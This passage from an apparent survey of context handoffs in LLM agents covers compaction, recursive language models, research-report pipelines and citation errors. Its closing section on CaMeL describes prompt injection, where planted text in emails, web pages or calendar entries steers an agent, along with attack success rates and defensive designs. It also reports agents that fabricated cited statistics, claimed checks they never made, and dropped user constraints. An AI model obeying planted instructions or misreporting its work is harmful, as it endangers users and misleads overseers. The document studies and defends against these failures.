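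Performance can start to degrade much earlier than that. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy on one benchmark once the input passed 16,000 tokens. On another, they used evidence in the middle of the context least. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Most models also made up answers more often when asked about things the documents never mentioned, though one model did not get worse at all.

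*FronTalk* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled long coding conversations fairly well, while Claude 4 Sonnet could do better when it was given less of the conversation, even as little as 10,000 tokens. All three models are now old. ATLAS, which has the broadest evidence on million-token inputs, appeared in May 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2.

Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), whose results Anchan and Sen discuss, report the clearest gain for a larger model. Their task mixed investors' transactions into long tables of prices. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it answered several times and took the most common answer, and 96.5 when it worked as an expert-designed team with separate agents for each investor. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the same design, presumably because it made too many mistakes even with a short context. The experts also gave the agents useful roles and wrote code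 to coordinate them, so shorter contexts may not explain all of GPT-5's gain.

### Notes written before anyone knows the question

In the ledger experiment, a note filled in correctly gave the next agent everything it needed, an advantage that better models would not remove. A release or reversal never refers back more than twelve transactions, and each note listed the last twelve, the balance and every open hold. Anchan and Sen knew the ledger's rules when they decided what the notes should contain, whereas the agents in the hidden-rule games had to write notes before they had worked out the rules.

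Even copying may have caused some errors. In the full chains, where most agents wrote their notes partly from an earlier note, the agents failed 3.3 to 3.4 per cent of non-fee steps. The single agent failed about 2 per cent of these steps at the same context lengths.

Anchan and Sen also discuss a system by Meyerson and colleagues that solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle in a million steps without an error. Each agent made one move and passed on the position of every disk. That description is short, and nothing else about the earlier moves affects the next one, so a handoff loses essentially nothing. On a task of that length, the handoff tax has to be around a millionth of a nat or less.

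Suppose that after 100 transactions, someone asks for the largest deposit among the first twenty. The 183-token final note doesn't contain it, so an agent given only that note couldn't answer, even though the note was the better choice for every question in the experiment. A single agent with the full history could find the deposit, though it might overlook it among 40,000 tokens.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) includes a task in which one agent knows an error code and another has a manual that gives a yes-or-no service decision for each of 16 or 64 codes. If the agent with the manual has to write before it learns the code, it can't tell which entry matters. A note with room for 16 of the 64 decisions will include the right one a quarter of the time, and a reader who guesses when it's missing will be right about 62 per cent of the time overall. A more capable writer can't do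 much about this, because no entry looks more important than another. If the agent with the manual learns the code first, a one-word answer is enough. If the other agent can open the manual itself, it needs to read only one entry.

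## Recursive language models and sources queried from outside the context

An agent that can open the original source can leave it outside its context and fetch the parts it needs, so it doesn't have to choose between a long history and a short summary. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system in which the model starts with the question and almost none of the material it needs to answer it.

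### An input stored as a variable

The system loads the long input as a variable in a Python session and tells the model the input's length and how to access it. The model then writes code, for instance to search for a word or extract a passage. The session runs the code and stores the results, but the model sees only a shortened version of what the code prints.

The code can also call a function that sends text to another language model and returns its answer. The model can call this function in a loop, so it can query a thousand slices of the input without writing a thousand separate requests. In the deeper versions, a sub-call gets its own Python session and can make further sub-calls, which is why the method is called recursive. The model can return its final answer as a variable, so the answer can be longer than the model's context window.

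One of the test questions comes with 1,000 documents, or 8.3 million tokens. It describes a town festival named after a vegetable stew and asks who won the beauty pageant in the festival's thirteenth year. GPT-5 answered it in three steps:

| Step | What GPT-5 did | What entered its context |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | The question, the instructions and the size of the collection |
| 1 | Searched for words such as "dinengdeng", "La Union" and "beauty pageant" | Up to five short extracts per search term |
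| 2 | Sent one promising article to a sub-call | The sub-call's answer, which named Maria Dalmacio |
| 3 | Had a second sub-call reread the article and a third shorten the winner's name | One line with the year, the anniversary, the pageant and the winner |

The answer was correct and cost about 8 cents. GPT-5 never had the whole article in its context, only extracts and what the sub-calls reported. The search also relied on GPT-5's prior knowledge, because the question doesn't name the stew and the model had to guess that it might be the Filipino dish dinengdeng. The last check covered the year, the anniversary and the winner, but not the question's other clues, such as when the town changed the festival's theme.

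### Accuracy and cost

In the 2026 revision of the paper, Zhang and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives on four benchmarks. CodeQA asks about large code repositories, and BrowseComp-Plus asks questions like the one about the stew. OOLONG has the model classify and count nearly every line of its input. OOLONG-Pairs asks for every pair of users that meets some condition, and its score penalises both missing and wrong pairs. These are the results for GPT-5, with the average cost per question in brackets. The recursive versions used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for sub-calls.

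| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the input directly | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0 (too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Summarise whenever the context fills | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Python session, no sub-calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
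| One level of sub-calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Three levels of sub-calls | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, most of the gain seems to come from keeping the source out of the context, not from recursion. OpenCode scored 18.0 on CodeQA and 0 on BrowseComp-Plus with the input in its prompt, but did slightly better than the recursive model with one level of sub-calls when the same input was in a file. Sub-calls matter much more on the OOLONG tasks, which depend on the meaning of every line and are poorly suited to keyword search.

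The method can also do worse than reading the input directly. Without sub-calls, GPT-5 scored eight points lower on OOLONG than it did reading directly, and cost more than twice as much. The open model Qwen3-Coder scored 36.0 on OOLONG at $0.06 a question when it read the input directly, but 26.0 at $1.03 a question with two levels of sub-calls. It often wrote faulty code, and with deeper recursion the sub-calls had the same problem. Even with GPT-5, the method consistently beat direct reading only on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens.

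The median recursive run cost less than the median direct reading, but a few very long runs pushed the average above it. In one failed run, Qwen3-Coder built a list of pairs in its first step and stored it in a variable. It then rebuilt the list several times and finally gave a wrong answer without using any of the stored lists. The run cost $1.12 for an input of 32,000 tokens. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reported redundant sub-calls, long delays and runaway token use.

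All these models are now old, and newer ones may write better code and waste fewer calls. But larger context windows don't remove the need for a method like this, since the BrowseComp-Plus collections contain 6 to 11 million tokens.

### What a query can miss

Every sub-call is a handoff. Suppose an agent uses a sub-call to check whether the blood-pressure drug works, and the sub-call reads the trial report and returns "Yes, in 212 adults." This answer omits the kidney exclusion, as the notes did in the original example. Unlike the agents in that example, this agent can still go back and ask about kidney disease, but the answer gives it no reason to.

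Searching has a similar weakness. A search for "side effects" won't find a sentence about who was excluded from the trial, and a search for "kidney" won't find a report that only mentions "renal impairment".

*KVMem* makes a formal argument about summaries that also applies to the decision to look something up. Because a summariser $C$ discards information, two different histories can have the same summary:

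$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \quad H_1 \neq H_2.$$

An agent that sees only the summary can't tell which history it came from, so it can't tell when it needs to open the original. Given a note like "Lowers blood pressure in adults", it would open the trial report only if it did so routinely or had some other reason to be suspicious.

### Summaries with a way back to the original

Several systems apply the same idea to an agent's own history. They replace old messages with something shorter but keep the originals and tell the agent where to find them. The blog Irrational Exuberance describes a simple version that saves the earlier context as a virtual file, which the agent can open after compaction. Claude Code similarly gives the agent the location of the full transcript.

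In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026), the agent itself chooses what to archive, writes a short summary and gets a file path in return. The archive contains only what the agent saw. If a tool cut off a long document, the missing part isn't in the archive, so the agent has to query the original source again to get it.

In *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026), software attaches the identifiers of the original messages to every summary, so the summariser can't drop them. Any agent can search the originals, but only a subagent can expand a summary into the full messages, because the restored text might take up too much of the main agent's context. The subagent reports its findings to the main agent as another summary.

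A locator may also point to a file that has changed since the agent read it. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) handles this by checking the version and contents before restoring anything, and by keeping the exact text in the context when recovery is uncertain.

Ehrlich and Blackman's coding agent scored 74.8 on OOLONG, compared with 70.3 for Claude Code using the same main model. But they attribute its lead on long inputs to a tool that sends each item to a separate model call, so the result is weak evidence about whether the locators helped. They also say they can't guarantee that an agent will use the locators.

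### How often agents look

In the most direct measurement, agents made little use of their access to original tool outputs. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, replaced old tool outputs with short placeholders and gave agents a tool for recalling the originals. They tested four models on two coding benchmarks with several context window sizes. In 36 of the 64 settings with the recall tool, agents never used it. On average, agents used it about once every two tasks with a 32,000-token window and less than once per hundred tasks with a 128,000-token window.

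Access to the recall tool didn't improve the results either. Agents with the tool did better than the same system without it in 15 of 32 comparisons, worse in 14 and equally well in three. The model that used the tool most, with 30 billion parameters, recalled outputs more than four times per task in one setting but scored 3.4 percentage points lower than without it.

Coding agents can return to a source without a recall tool by opening the file again. *CliffCompaction* (2026) counted how often agents did this on SWE-bench Verified. When compaction removed tool outputs and left a visible gap, the agents reread files 3.8 to 5.0 more times per task than they did with the full history. When a summary replaced the outputs, they took only 1.26 extra steps of any kind. According to the paper, agents are satisfied with a plausible paraphrase, while a gap shows them that something is missing.

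Rereading uses extra tokens. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) analysed nine coding sessions and found that 24 of 61 rereads repeated material the agent had read before a compaction. In the worst session, the agent used about 31,600 tokens fetching the same content again.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, examined what agents request when they do go back to the sources. They started from a session that one of their in-house tools had generated, in which Claude Sonnet, playing a human user, asked why text copied from a terminal program contained stray line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, planned to fix this by intercepting the program's copy function. It had stated this plan only in its reasoning, and its context filled up before it wrote any of the code.

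Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from that point many times, compacting it in different ways. Their own compactor keeps the agent's visible messages word for word and adds guidance on what it removed and how to recover it. They also tested it without this guidance and compared it with pi-vcc, a widely used extension that keeps a shorter digest, and with an ordinary model-written summary.

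| Method | Runs that kept the plan | Runs that used the recovery tool | Lookups about the design or earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 | | |
| Their compactor | 24 of 35 | 26 of 35 | 8 of 37 |
| The same without guidance | 20 of 35 | 16 of 35 | 0 of 37 |
| pi-vcc | 12 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 6 of 95 |
| Model-written summary | 13 of 35 | No tool | |

These agents used their tools far more than the agents in Fan and colleagues' study. This may be because they had just lost most of their history at once, while the other agents had lost only old tool outputs, many of which they could get again. Even so, most of their lookups were for exact tool output, such as an earlier test result, and few were about what the agent had decided.

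With the full version of Woolford and Suzuki's compactor, six agents made lookups that returned the original plan. Five adopted it immediately and kept to it. The sixth did its lookup only after settling on another approach, and it told the user that the fix was impossible.

Other agents had the tool but didn't use it when they needed it. One correctly named the question it had been working on before compaction, then reconstructed the answer from its shortened history and reached a different conclusion. Another wrote that "the conclusion was probably..." and guessed. A third did search the whole relevant stretch with pi-vcc and said it now had "the complete context", but pi-vcc's tool can't return an agent's reasoning, which was the only place this agent had stated its decision.

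The model-written summaries were often wrong as well as incomplete. Of the 35, 26 included the unqualified claim that an extension could not intercept the copy function, although the agent had already worked out how to intercept it. Twelve agents checked some claim in their summary, but almost always a minor, easily tested one about trailing spaces. They tended to accept the claim about the copy function as settled, and some said they had confirmed it themselves.

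The experiment covers one decision in one session, and the researchers designed the method that did best. The guidance clearly changed what the agents looked up, but removing it did not significantly reduce the number that kept the plan. With the researchers' compactor, agents that used the recovery tool kept the plan more often (20 of 26, compared with 4 of 9 that didn't use it), though this could just mean that more careful agents did both.

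### Instructions that an agent has no reason to look up

A user's instruction is especially hard to recover this way because the agent may not notice that it's missing. An agent usually notices when it needs a test result it doesn't have, but it can forget "don't delete anything until I confirm" and carry on working.

After the inbox experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang and colleagues measured how often such instructions survive. They inserted instructions into long chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions, mostly of about 100,000 tokens, then compacted the sessions with various methods. On average, only 17 per cent of the instructions survived. Two methods that didn't use a language model's judgement kept almost none, which lowers the average. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer sessions, kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent depending on the material. No method kept more than 28.6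 per cent of the instructions that already existed in real coding tasks.

Many of the test sessions were also artificial. Each long chat was made by joining more than 100 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably have treated an instruction from the first as out of date. Salle and colleagues found that in real coding sessions, 81 per cent of users' constraints survived the next compaction.

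However, measuring the loss from a single compaction understates the risk for a long job. When Salle and colleagues gave an agent three rules once at the start, its summaries had lost an average of 0.92 rules after the first compaction and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Each new summary started from one that had already lost some of the rules.

In Wang and colleagues' remedy, a small model reads each of the user's messages and copies any lasting instruction into a separate list. The system adds that list to every compacted context, so the agent doesn't have to look anything up. The lists contained 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers per question, the agents' choices followed the instructions 93 to 96 per cent of the time, up from about 54 per cent with the compacted context alone.

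## Research reports whose writers reopen the documents

Agents with a tool for reopening their sources often don't use it. Systems that write research reports, usually called deep research agents, search the web, read dozens of pages and produce a long report with citations. Such a system can give the writer the source text as a fixed step, so that it doesn't rely on the agent to decide when to reopen a source.

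Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes how the company's Research system divides work and includes a short sketch of the code. Suppose a doctor asks which blood-pressure drugs suit patients with kidney disease. A lead agent splits the question into parts, perhaps one for each class of drug, and starts a subagent for each. The subagents run in parallel, each with a search tool and a tool for reading documents. One subagent opens the trial report from the earlier example and returns "distilled findings", which the lead agent combines with the other subagents' findings. In the sketch, the lead agent receives only these findings, so it can't recover the kidney exclusion if the subagent leaves it out.

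According to Anthropic, multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because they duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results at each handoff. They often take longer overall but cover more material. Anthropic reports "substantial accuracy improvements" for search, without a figure, but these are for the whole system. Measuring how much condensing the findings reduces accuracy would require running the same system with a lead agent that also reads the documents, and the post reports no such test.

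### Anthropic's advice in 2026

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (April 2026) calls the lead agent "an information bottleneck" and warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs. For research, it suggests that agents covering academic papers, industry reports, patents and news write their findings to a shared database or file system, where the others can read them immediately. The post gives no measurements for this design either. Because the agents store findings, a bad summary could spread to every agent unless they also save the underlying passages.

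A shared store can work at a very large scale. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But formal proofs are unusually safe to share, because a computer can check each step. To check a finding about a drug trial, an agent has to go back to the trial report.

By October, Anthropic was advising many companies to use fewer subagents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several business deployments, a single agent that loaded instructions and tools as needed frequently produced better results than a team of agents, often at lower cost. The German site KIberblick summarised the advice in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) and listed the detail lost at each handoff among the reasons.

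The Research system still uses subagents. Anthropic recommends them for parallel tasks that need fresh context windows "that can be discarded once the task is done". In a research system, though, those windows contain the source text, so discarding them is harmless only if the system has saved that text where the writer can reach it.

### WebWeaver's outline and evidence store

*WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around such a store. A planner agent searches and outlines the report, and a writer agent turns the outline into prose.

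When the planner runs a search, a separate model uses titles and previews to pick promising pages. For each page, the model writes a short summary, which goes into the planner's context, and a longer set of quotations and data, which goes into the store under an identifier. As the planner keeps searching and revising its outline, it lists the identifiers of the supporting evidence beside each section.

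The writer works through the outline one section at a time. It fetches the evidence listed for that section, plans what to say and writes. The system then replaces the evidence with a placeholder before the next section. The planner therefore gives the writer an outline and a set of locators for the evidence, so the writer never has to use the planner's summaries as evidence.

On the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of expert-level research tasks, the planner saved an average of 112 pages per question. The summaries of those pages came to about 15,000 tokens and the stored evidence to about 67,000, or roughly 130 and 600 tokens per page. So the writer sees much more of each page than the planner does, but still only an extract. The extracting model selected that extract to fit a search query, so it might have left out the sentence about kidney disease.

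Li, Guan and colleagues compared the writing method with a writer that had the entire store in its context. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.

| Measure | Whole store | Evidence for one section at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | 86.73 | 93.37 |
| Insight | 42.72 | 50.02 |
| Readability | 43.82 | 49.79 |
| Support (on a second benchmark, DeepResearchGym) | 90.95 | 98.73 |

Citation accuracy is the percentage of citations whose source supports the claim, and a judge model assigned all of these scores. The gains are good evidence for reducing the context load, but both writers had the extracts, so the comparison doesn't test whether extracts work better than summaries. That would have required a third writer that received only the planner's summaries.

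In another test, the planner revised the outline over three rounds, and the finished reports' scores rose from 48.85 to 50.82 for comprehensiveness and from 46.33 to 48.35 for insight. A judge model also rated how well the outlines matched the available evidence, and on DeepResearchGym that rating rose from 51.2 to 73.6. The match matters because the writer can fetch only what the outline lists.

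The results depended heavily on the model running both agents:

| Model | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 25.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-30B after extra training | 85.9% |

All five models had the same kind of access to the evidence. The smallest got three quarters of its citations wrong until Li, Guan and colleagues trained it on about 3,300 planning runs and 3,100 writing runs by a stronger model. A writer given the right passages may therefore still not use them properly, although all of these models are now old, and a current one would probably need less training.

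### Adding source passages to summaries of summaries

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) makes the missing comparison between summaries and passages in a simpler setting. It starts from a common method for summarising texts too long for a model's context window. The system cuts the text into chunks of 8,000 tokens, summarises each one, and repeatedly merges neighbouring summaries into new ones until one is left. After the first round, the model works from summaries without the original text.

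Ou and Lapata reintroduced the source text in two ways. In the Replace versions, the model received passages from the source instead of the intermediate summaries. In the Support versions, it received both and used the passages as evidence when merging the summaries. The passages were about as long as the summaries they accompanied.

They also tried three ways of choosing the passages:

- Extract used a small model trained to pick out a text's most important sentences.
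- Retrieve used each summary as a search query and took the passages that matched it best.
- Cite had the model cite numbered passages as it wrote each summary, and kept the passages it cited most often.

The test material was 151 sets of US federal court documents, averaging 156,000 tokens, and 194 books published after 2022, averaging 133,000. Ou and Lapata scored each final summary in several ways. PRISMA splits the summary and an expert's summary into single facts and measures how well the two sets agree, with penalties for both missing and unsupported facts. AlignScore compares the summary with the source text and takes no account of whether it includes the important points. These are the results for the larger of two models, Llama 3.1 70B:

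| Method | Court cases, PRISMA | Court cases, AlignScore | Books, PRISMA | Books, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 48.2 | 76.3 | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Extract, Support | 49.7 | 79.0 | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Retrieve, Support | 49.8 | 78.8 | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| Cite, Support | 46.8 | 83.9 | 40.8 | 57.0 |
| Extract, Replace | 42.7 | 79.9 | 23.5 | 59.7 |
| Retrieve, Replace | 43.8 | 80.3 | 25.4 | 66.7 |
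| Cite, Replace | 40.6 | 85.8 | 21.8 | 78.4 |

Adding extracted passages to the summaries raised the PRISMA score by 1.5 points on court cases and 3.4 on books. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 2.0 and 1.4. These gains are modest, and the merging model also received more text, which may account for some of the improvement.

Removing the summaries hurt the results, especially for books, where PRISMA scores fell by 17 to 20 points. AlignScore rose, because a summary written from quotations stays close to the source's wording. Ou and Lapata read the Replace summaries and found that many dwelt on casual dialogue or descriptions of scenes. A summary can cover several events in the space a passage takes to cover one. Letting the smaller model merge 32,000 tokens at a time instead of 8,000 raised the Retrieve version's PRISMA score on books from 23.3 to 27.9, still well below the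 38.4 reached with both summaries and passages.

Ou and Lapata also checked the summaries of one novel by hand. The book fully supported 72.7 per cent of the claims in the Extract, Support summary; 59.1 per cent in the summary made from summaries only; and 48.8 per cent in the Extract, Replace summary. The first two percentages could come from as few as 22 claims each, in which case they differ by three claims.

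How a system chooses passages may affect what it can repair. Retrieve searches with the summary's words, so it tends to find passages about things the summary already mentions. Extract picks sentences without using the summary, so it can bring back something the summary left out. Extract scored higher than Retrieve with both models on books and with the smaller model on court cases, and about the same with the larger model on court cases. Its ability to recover omissions could explain the higher scores, but Ou and Lapata had also trained the extracting model on similar texts, which could have produced the same advantage.

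Another version asked the model to cite passages in its summaries. When the model merged those summaries, it had the citations at every step but did not see the cited passages again. This version's PRISMA scores, 47.3 on court cases and 38.8 on books, were lower than those of ordinary merging.

### Citations added after the draft

Many systems add citations only when the text is finished. Suppose the lead agent in the doctor's example has written, "In a twelve-week trial, the drug lowered blood pressure in 212 adults with normal kidney function." A citation agent searches the documents, finds a passage in the trial report that fully supports this sentence, and adds the reference. The same passage explains that patients with kidney disease clear the drug slowly, which is what the doctor most needs to know. The citation agent doesn't add this information because its job is to find support for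 existing sentences.

A writer with the passage in its context sees the explanation while deciding what to write, so it can include the explanation, though it may still leave it out. To catch the omission, a late citation pass would have to compare the draft with everything relevant in the source and then revise the text. Checking for omitted caveats is a different task from finding support for what the draft already says.

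Late citation, which means adding citations to a draft, does well on the usual tests. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared late-citation methods with methods that cite during writing. Nearly all of them used the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Human judges found that the evidence backed every claim in 78 per cent of the late-cited answers, compared with 69 per cent of the others. Citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection appeared in 37 per cent of the late-cited answers and 41 per cent of the others.

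The more advanced late method also included 75 per cent of the expected sources on one set of questions, twice as many as its counterpart. On a set of claims to verify, citing during writing was more precise but included only 27 per cent of the expected sources, while late citation included 74 per cent. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend late citation for most high-stakes uses.

Their measures test whether the citations are real, sufficient and relevant to the claims in the text, so none would detect the missing explanation in the doctor's answer. The claims to be verified had wording that was fixed in advance, so the late method could not have added a qualification to them even if it had found one. Late citation is a reasonable way to make a report easier to check, but it comes too late to improve the writer's understanding of the sources.

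The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 58 per cent of the methods that draw on outside evidence retrieve it before writing, while 18 per cent write first and look for support afterwards. However, retrieving evidence first doesn't ensure that the final writer sees it, since a subagent may pass on only a note.

### Citation errors in current research agents

Published figures for citation quality vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites accuracy rates on DeepResearch Bench of 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 per cent for Claude with search. On DRACO, a newer set of 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity, a search company, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality and 68 per cent for factual accuracy.

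A report with high citation accuracy can also be missing many citations. Suppose 100 of its claims need a source, 30 of them have one citation each, and 27 of those citations support their claims. Citation accuracy is 90 per cent, but a reader can verify only 27 per cent of the claims from the cited sources. Citation recall is this second figure, the share of claims needing a source that the cited sources support.

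Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured recall on 20 questions for the three systems that led DeepResearch Bench's open-source ranking in May 2026. Nvidia's AI-Q reached 58.7 per cent, MS-Agent 28.5 per cent and TrajectoryKit 7.1 per cent. TrajectoryKit often cited sources for statistics it had invented, but its reports scored about as well for overall quality as MS-Agent's. The quality score was therefore a poor guide to whether readers could trust the text.

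To find where the errors began, Hirsch and colleagues compared sentences by each agent with the material that agent had received. An error could be an unsupported statement, reliance on an uncited statement, or a missing or incomplete citation. In AI-Q, the pattern was clear:

| Text in AI-Q | Made from | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts | One page, copied word for word | 3.8% |
| Search summaries | All the pages returned for a query | 62.0% |
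| Research notes | Extracts and search summaries | 70.8% |
| Final report | Research notes | 30.9% |

Paraphrasing a single document doesn't always do much harm. When MS-Agent summarised one page at a time, only 0.9 per cent of its sentences had errors. Combining several documents seems to be harder, although the models differ too. AI-Q uses a small model to write its research notes and a much stronger one to write the final report, which probably explains part of the difference between them.

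The final writer still caused most of the errors that readers would see. Hirsch and colleagues traced faulty sentences in AI-Q's reports backwards through the system and attributed 84.7 per cent of the errors to the lead agent, which wrote the report. Most were citation errors, but about 30 per cent of the lead agent's errors were statements its notes didn't support. The tracing stops at the first agent whose own work contains an error, so it may miss an earlier error in the same sentence. A model made these judgements and agreed exactly with human annotators on 76 per cent of 50 sentences.

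Hirsch and colleagues then replaced the research notes given to the lead agent with word-for-word extracts from the pages the notes cited. In a separate test, they kept the notes and added one instruction, "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations". Both tests used 50 questions.

| Version of AI-Q | Report quality | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6 | 64.5% | 87.6% |
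| Extracts in place of notes | 52.4 | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Notes with the added instruction | 52.6 | 69.6% | 91.0% |

This is the most direct test of handing off quoted passages in a working research system. Recall rose by 5.2 percentage points and precision by 6.5, with almost no change in quality. But the standard errors for recall are about 4 points in each version, so the recall gain could be due to chance. The single added sentence also raised recall as much as the extracts did. Hirsch and colleagues didn't try the two changes together, which would be the natural next step because they address different problems.

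Removing the notes did no harm here, although removing the summaries did a lot of harm in Ou and Lapata's experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that AI-Q's planner outlines the report, so the lead agent already has a guide to what to cover and needs the extracts only for evidence. WebWeaver's writer also has an outline. A model that has to summarise a novel from scattered quotations has no comparable guide to which events matter.

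The extracts still depend on earlier agents. AI-Q's lead agent received text only from pages that the research notes cited, so it could not see a page that a researcher had read but not cited. Copying can also remove context. In 3.8 per cent of AI-Q's extracts and 6.4 per cent of MS-Agent's, the full page did not support the extract as it stood.

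## CaMeL and the reasons to keep documents away from an acting agent

Copying a page word for word into an agent's context also copies anything an attacker has planted there. An email, web page or shared file can contain text that looks like an instruction, and a model that reads it may follow it instead of the user's request, which security researchers call prompt injection. An agent that can send emails, move money or delete files could then do far more damage than one that only writes reports, so there is a strong case for never letting it read untrusted documents.

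In Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, the computer scientist Florian Tramèr explains that an agent receives only text and has to work out which parts are instructions and which are data. He thinks models have improved at this but are "still very, very far from being reliable".

Newer models resist the standard attacks well. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 test cases on each of five models without any added defence. The attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. But the tests use fixed attacks, while a real attacker can keep trying new ones. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, point out that OpenAI's automated tester consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

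*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) assumes that the model will sometimes fail and therefore argues for securing the whole system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

Giving the agent a summary instead of the document doesn't satisfy this rule. The agent that wrote the summary may have repeated or obeyed the planted text, so the summary deserves no more trust than the document. The security argument therefore counts against ordinary handoffs as well as re-grounding.

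### How CaMeL works

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models, one that has tools but never sees untrusted text and one that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) built on this idea with a system called CaMeL. Its planner sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A reader model without tools extracts values from documents when the program calls for them. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it.

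Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates this with a user who wants to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

| Step | What happens | What the planner has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner writes a program that fetches the email, has the reader find Bob's address and sends the reminder there | The request |
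| 2 | The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as untrusted | The request |
| 3 | The reader returns an address, which inherits the email's label | The request |
| 4 | The interpreter checks whether the user's rules already list this address as trusted | The request |
| 5 | If they do, it sends the reminder; if not, it can ask the user first | The request |

The planner chose the actions before any model read the email, so nothing in the email can add an action. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), planted text in such a system can only make an answer wrong.

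A wrong answer from the reader, such as a stranger's address, can still do harm. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this weakness in Willison's original design and added the labels to deal with it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such systems mathematically, shows that the extracted address keeps its "untrusted" label until the check before sending. But checking the recipient doesn't protect the content of a message. If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, a planted calendar entry could still change what the boss reads.

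Because the plan is a program, other software can inspect it before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network. Before the agent does any work, the paper's checker can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and send it back to the planner for repair. The checker simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

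### Passing on a value without reading it

CaMeL's planner refers to Bob's address by a variable name, so it can direct the address to the mail tool without ever seeing it. It can do the same with a whole file. If a user asks the agent to forward a contract, the interpreter can attach the original, and no model has a chance to shorten or rephrase it. (An extracted address is slightly less safe, because the reader has to copy it out correctly.)

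Software can also let an agent read a text without letting the agent alter it. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that compiles bibliographies from the publications database DBLP. The agent can read, sort and select entries, but software rejects any program that would write an entry from a source other than DBLP.

In the blood-pressure example, passing the trial report by reference would have preserved the sentence about kidney disease. But a reference, like a copied citation, would have changed the treatment plan only if an agent had opened the report.

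Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, tested how much reading earlier results helps an agent reuse them. They split the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, into series of requests. Their system stored the result of each step and showed the planner only a description of it. When a later request needed a stored result, the planner retrieved it 95.4 per cent of the time.

The system completed 62.5 per cent of tasks this way, and 65.9 per cent when the planner could read the stored values. With that access, completion rose from 56.2 to 81.3 per cent on banking tasks but fell from 70 to 50 per cent on travel tasks. The planner was a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. Both versions had a separate reader that could examine the values, so the result shows that the planner could often leave reading to another model, not that reading is unimportant.

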